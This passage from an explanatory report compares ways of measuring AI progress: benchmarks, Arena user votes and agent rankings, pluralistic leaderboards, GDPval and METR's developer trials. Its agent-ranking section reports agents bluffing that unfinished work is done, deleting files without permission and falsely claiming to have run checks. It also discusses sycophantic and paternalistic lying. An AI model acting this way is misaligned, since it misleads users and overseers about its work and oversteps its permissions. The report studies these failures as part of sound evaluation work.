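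Arena has an advantage here because its prompts come from people using a chatbot, which should make them harder to distinguish from ordinary use than a well-known set of exam questions.

### When there is something to check against

Evaluators can often repair a benchmark because they can check its results independently. If an engineer shows that a test rejects a correct fix, the maintainers can replace the test and rescore the old answers. A vote only records a preference, so nobody can call it a mistake without an outside standard, like the one researchers applied to Arena's mathematics votes.

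This makes benchmarks easier to repair, but not necessarily harder to game in the meantime. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for about five months before reporting that roughly 30% of it was broken. In simulations of developers, evaluators and users, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) found that keeping some questions private did not always narrow the gap between benchmark scores and user satisfaction.

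The advantage also shrinks as tasks become more open-ended. Even on SWE-bench Pro, the engineers called more problems broken than the agent-assisted review did, partly because it takes judgement to decide whether a programmer should have inferred an unstated requirement. OpenAI's February post recommends more tests like GDPval, in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the work as a whole. Those reviewers can check the figures in a business plan, but their overall grade is a form of approval from better-informed people. Kazeev and Phan proposed judging by whether the business survived, which would be more independent, but the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time the result was known.

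## Which measure should judge progress?

People want different things from AI, so they would disagree about which measure shows progress even if every benchmark were sound and every vote honest.

### Correct work or satisfied users

METR and Epoch AI base their measures on the view that models progress when they do harder tasks correctly. The main argument for this view is that tests can check work too hard for most people to judge, such as a program that none of its reviewers could have written. Choosing the tasks is difficult, because an index built from mathematics, science and coding can rise for years without showing whether chatbots have got better at explaining a medicine label.

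Arena's founders think people should judge systems made for people. The best-known statement of this view is Angelopoulos's remark that nobody needs a PhD to have a valuable opinion. Arena wrote of AI's "alignment with the needs and preferences of all users" when it released its ranking software.

Users also bring their own tasks. Arena says the work people give to agents is becoming more varied and difficult, so it wants an evaluation that grows with use. Without users' tasks, a benchmark's designers have to guess what people will want next year. This is a strong reason to let users supply the questions but a weaker one to let them mark the answers. When one answer to a maths question was right and the other wrong, Arena's voters chose the right one only 74% of the time.

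### Accuracy as a floor

Kazeev and Phan want developers to maximise competence, meaning how well a model solves the user's actual problem, and to treat factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits on how the model may do so. They don't want evaluators to trade accuracy against approval at all.

Suppose model X is 98% accurate and wins 45% of votes against model Y, which is 95% accurate and wins 55%. If a combined score gives accuracy and approval equal weight, Y beats X by 75 to 71.5 because its ten-point lead in approval outweighs its three-point deficit in accuracy. Requiring a minimum accuracy of 97% would rule Y out regardless of its votes. Somebody still has to choose that minimum, and a model could meet any such limit by refusing every question. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat refusal as a fallback for when no acceptable answer exists.

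Kazeev and Phan also see a danger in judging advice purely by its results. A chatbot could stop the person with the cold from drinking the sachet by claiming that one mouthful would be fatal, and that lie would count as a success if only outcomes were measured. They call sycophancy and paternalism mirror images because both deceive people, the first to please them and the second for their own good. They therefore make honesty a constraint rather than one more item in the total.

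The weak point is how strictly to apply the limits. Kazeev and Phan concede that users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch, so they would let it write the pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. That seems sensible, but it means the limits depend partly on what users will tolerate.

### Well-being months later

Anderson and colleagues focus on advice about relationships, habits and hard decisions, where the answer someone enjoys may not be the one that helps. They cite research in which people readily took personal advice from AI but were no better off for it. For such advice, they want developers to judge an optional chatbot mode by later results, such as less regret or steady progress towards the user's goals. Users would choose whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them, and could overrule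 its objections.

Such results are hard to use in training. If someone asks a chatbot 200 questions over six months and ends up happier, nobody can say which answers deserve the credit. Testing a finished model is more practical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two versions, a company needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group. For a small difference of 0.1 on a well-being questionnaire, that is 1,600 people per group, a tiny number for a popular chatbot. The harder part is getting them to answer months later, by which time the company may have replaced the model.

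Companies also have less reason to run this kind of test than to run a vote, because the best result might be that someone needs the chatbot less, which would look like a failure in the usage figures. If the mode is optional, nobody is forced to hear tough advice, but the people most attached to flattery may never switch it on.

### The case against both benchmarks and votes

Landgrebe and Smith accept neither benchmarks nor votes as evidence that machines are approaching general intelligence. They argue that high benchmark scores come from overlap between the training data and the test. They think votes show what appeals to typical users on typical questions, not how a model performs in "sustained, consequential, multi-turn tasks".

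This rests on a claim about prediction, which Landgrebe and Smith illustrate with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability in each round. The average wealth of many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. Such a process is non-ergodic, which means that the average over many cases doesn't describe what happens along a single path. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life is non-ergodic in a much deeper way, because it keeps producing situations that past data doesn't cover. If they are right, no model trained on past data could reproduce human intelligence.

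They also answer the argument that a computer could in principle simulate a brain because a brain is a physical system. They reply that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state for roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles.

But scores have also risen sharply on tests designed to limit overlap with training data. Landgrebe and Smith cite the 23% that leading models scored on SWE-bench Pro at its release, but the best score had reached 80.3% before their paper appeared in October 2026. Contamination may explain some of that rise. Faulty problems can't explain all of it, because the rise covers far more problems than the engineers found faulty. GPT-6 Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games when both used the same harness.

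Landgrebe and Smith could answer that games have fixed rules and life does not, and no score on a set of games can refute that. But faulty benchmarks don't show that general intelligence is impossible either, and a model doesn't have to reproduce a brain to be useful. Landgrebe and Smith themselves call language models very effective at programming when people review the output carefully. Better programming tests would measure progress at that task whether or not general intelligence is possible.

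### Whose approval counts

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. When they ranked the models separately for each language family, the overall top five moved by an average of 5 to 14 places. Grok 4, one of those five, came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

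Some of this movement is probably noise. A group of only 50 votes was enough for a separate ranking. That is less than one vote per model, and a model can come last in a group that small by losing a single match.

Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, because each is matched by someone else's vote for the other model in the same pair. This would happen even if everybody had the same tastes, provided each vote had a 64% chance of going to the better model. Then 36 votes in 100 would go to the worse model and cancel another 36.

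Grouping the votes by language made the winners much easier to predict than grouping them by task. That is better evidence of real differences, although small groups are also easier to fit by chance. The type of task can still matter near the top of the ranking. Arena (2026) had Gemini 4 Carbon seven points ahead in its text ranking of 22 November, but only one point ahead on prompts about software and IT, which made up a third of the votes.

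Moondra and colleagues propose publishing a handful of rankings instead of one. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the single ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one ranking predicts it closely enough. This test is generous, because two confident rankings in opposite orders would cover every vote, even if people voted at random. Several rankings are useful only if people can tell beforehand which one suits them. That is easy when rankings are divided by language, since a Hebrew speaker can look up the results for Hebrew.

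Rankings based on users' votes leave out people who are affected by an answer but never see it. When a chatbot tells a user they were right in a quarrel, for example, the person waiting for an apology can't vote on the answer. Anderson and colleagues would treat harm to others as a limit on what a model may do for its user.

### How a ranking could represent a minority

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of users rank six models A, B, C, D, E, F and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. The Bradley–Terry ranking follows the majority and puts A, B and C on top, so a user from the minority who tries the top three gets the three models they like least.

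Collecting more votes on separate pairs of models would not reveal the problem. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a second population in which voters split 60 to 40 on every pair, just as before, but everyone's favourite is A, B or C. Both populations produce identical results on separate pairs, so a site can tell them apart only if it knows which votes came from the same person.

Haghtalab and colleagues want rankings to satisfy a rule called local stability. For every cut-off $k$, no more than $1/k$ of users should prefer any one model outside the top $k$ to all the models inside it. In the example, 40% of users prefer F to all of the top three, which is more than the third allowed. Moving F to third place satisfies the rule, and the majority still sees its two favourites first.

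They also designed a method that approximately satisfies the rule, using several comparisons from each user. For choosing a group of $k$ models, they proved a limit of about $16/k$ of users instead of $1/k$. For a top ten, $16/10$ is more than all the users, so the limit guarantees nothing. In tests with data derived from Arena votes, the method did better than its proven limit, while the Bradley–Terry ranking sometimes broke the rule.

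The method needs more votes from each voter as $k$ grows. Arena's text ranking had collected 9.2 million votes by November 2026, and the site gets more than ten million visitors a month, so most visitors can't be voting often in that ranking. A ranking for each language would be easier to introduce, though it wouldn't help minorities who share the majority's language but have different tastes.

### How closely approval and capability agree

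Approval and capability rankings usually agree about which models are strong and which are weak. On the French site Compar:IA, the ranking by votes had a correlation of 0.72 with Epoch's index of many benchmarks. The two kinds of ranking agree less about which models are best.

Epoch AI's *Models* catalogue ranks models by that index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is first with 166 points. OpenAI has six of the top ten places and Anthropic has the other four. But Arena's text ranking on 22 November had no OpenAI model in its top 15, although Arena had added GPT-6 Astra in September. Google held the top three places in Arena's ranking but has none in Epoch's top ten, partly because all ten of those models came out before Google's Gemini 4 models.

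That doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's position. Astra leads Epoch's capability index, but in Arena's text ranking it had no more than the 1,493 points of the fifteenth-placed model. Voters should therefore prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to Astra at least 55% of the time, which is a modest preference. Anthropic's 1 September model, Claude Fable 5.1, does well on both measures, ranking second on Epoch's index and ninth in Arena's text ranking.

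In a sharper example, a March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o was 101st in the text ranking, ahead of GPT-5 at 113th, even though GPT-5 is better at mathematics, coding and science. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew came later, so it can't explain the higher rank. GPT-5 was first when it launched, so the order of two older models can change as Arena collects votes and adds opponents.

### Professionals as blind judges

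Evaluators can also keep human judges but choose ones who are able to check the work. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other people in the same occupation then compared a model's output with a professional's, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. By March 2026 OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.4 won or tied in 83%.

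These judges are experts, but two of them agreed only about 71% of the time. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as document layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. A single win rate combines these results, but a law firm would want to see them separately. GDPval also gave each model everything it needed at the start and graded one finished piece of work, so it doesn't show how a model copes with a client who changes their mind.

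### Arena's agent rankings

Arena's agent ranking, launched in June 2026, compares models' average results on users' jobs instead of using side-by-side votes. When a user gives an agent a job, the site picks the model behind it at random. If three models succeed on 60%, 50% and 40% of jobs, the average is 50%, so their "net improvements" are +10, 0 and −10 points. Because the choice is random, the first model's lead doesn't come from easier jobs or more patient users. On 13 August, Arena (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first at +12.19% and GPT-5.6 Sol second at +10.86%.

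At launch, Arena averaged five signals to get the overall result.

| Signal | What counts in a model's favour | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on a task is "approve" | User |
| Praise or complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaints | User |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's correction of a mistake | User |
| Bash recovery | The agent recovers quickly after a failed command | Computer |
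| Tool hallucination | The agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

Three of the five depend on the user's reaction, so this was still mostly a measure of approval. Arena noticed that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". If two agents both skip the last of four parts, and one admits it while the other claims to have finished all four, a user who doesn't check will probably approve of the second.

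The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on 8 October 2026, measures such failures directly. It covers 27 models and 90,000 agent sessions, and counts unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion. Some agents deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that never took place. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best performers. The index is an important addition, though it can only count the failures that Arena detects.

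Arena has also had to fix two of its original signals. Steerability used to measure only whether a model fixed a mistake after a correction, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Bash recovery had the same fault because it left out sessions in which no command failed. Arena changed steerability on 30 September and bash recovery on 12 October.

An AI judge now decides which commands failed. Arena's research found that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer those responses. Deciding whether a command failed leaves less room for taste than choosing between answers, but the judge would still be worth checking for bias towards agents built on the same model as itself.

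Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) applies this approach to programming jobs. Its results on 22 November were quite different from those of the text votes.

| Model and setting | Text votes | Coding Index | Task completion alone | Median cost per coding task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1st | 7th | 6th | $2.17 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 3rd | 4th (preliminary) | 4th | $4.55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5th | 5th | 8th | $4.71 |
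| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8th | 1st | 2nd | $33.11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 9th | 10th | 11th | $16.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | Below 15th | 8th | 5th | $13.43 |

Claude Fable 5.2 led the Coding Index by 107 points, although it was eight points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 on task completion. Its lead came from the other signals, which cover users' praise and complaints, corrections, and failed commands. Someone who mainly wants finished code might reasonably choose Sonnet 5.5, which was cheaper at $8.38 per task, but would miss that option if they read only the combined score.

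### METR's developer trial

Even people who use a tool every day can misjudge its effect on their work. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. If surveyed, these programmers would have reported a clear success.

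The trial was small and covered experts working on familiar code, where AI has the least to add. The tools have also improved a lot since then. METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for the newcomers. Both estimates were also consistent with no effect.

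METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks the real benefit was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Users' approval of AI therefore distorted the comparison, because it kept out some of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most.

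### Choosing measures for three uses

A medical question service should set a minimum safety standard before it considers user approval. Suppose clinicians find dangerous advice in 2 of model A's answers to 2,000 test questions and in 20 of model B's, while users prefer B 60% of the time. At 100,000 questions a month, A would give about 100 dangerous answers and B about 1,000. The service should choose A and use votes only to improve A's wording. It should also check more answers before launch, because with only two failures in the sample, A's true figure could be 300 a month or more. The test questions should cover every language the service offers.

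Accurate answers are not enough if people don't describe their symptoms well or don't understand the reply. In a randomised trial that Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The AI models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people using whatever they normally would at home. Those models dated from 2024, but newer ones could have the same problem. The service should therefore give members of the public realistic cases and measure whether they choose the right action, such as calling an ambulance or waiting a day.

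**A writing assistant** is the product best suited to judging by user votes, provided the voters are the people who will use it and they vote on drafts of their own documents. The developer could show each writer two drafts without naming the models that produced them, record which one the writer chooses, and then measure how much of it the writer keeps. If 60% of writers prefer a plain style and 40% strongly prefer an ornate one, offering both serves them better than offering only the plain style.

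Accuracy still needs a separate check, because an invented quotation can read well. For some documents, the reader's reaction matters more than the writer's. A tenant asking their landlord to fix the heating may enjoy a furious draft, but a better test is which version gets the heating fixed.

A team choosing a **coding agent** should try each candidate on the team's own recent tasks, with tests the agent can't see and engineers who review the code without knowing which agent wrote it. The team should reject any agent that deletes files without permission, however good its code is. It should also run the test in the software it will use. Arena tried 21 combinations of model and harness and found that the harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar.

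A team with two acceptable agents could then assign each new task to one of them at random for a month or two. Nobody would have to work without AI, which would avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second study. For each task, the team would record any bugs that appear later and the time until the code is ready to use, including review and repairs.

The team can then choose between them on cost. By Arena's figures, Claude Fable 5.2 costs about $31 more per task than Gemini 4 Carbon. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, Fable has to save about 19 more minutes of it per task to cover the difference. The team should work out the time saved from its records, since the programmers in METR's study misjudged their own speed by the equivalent of far more than 19 minutes on a two-hour job.
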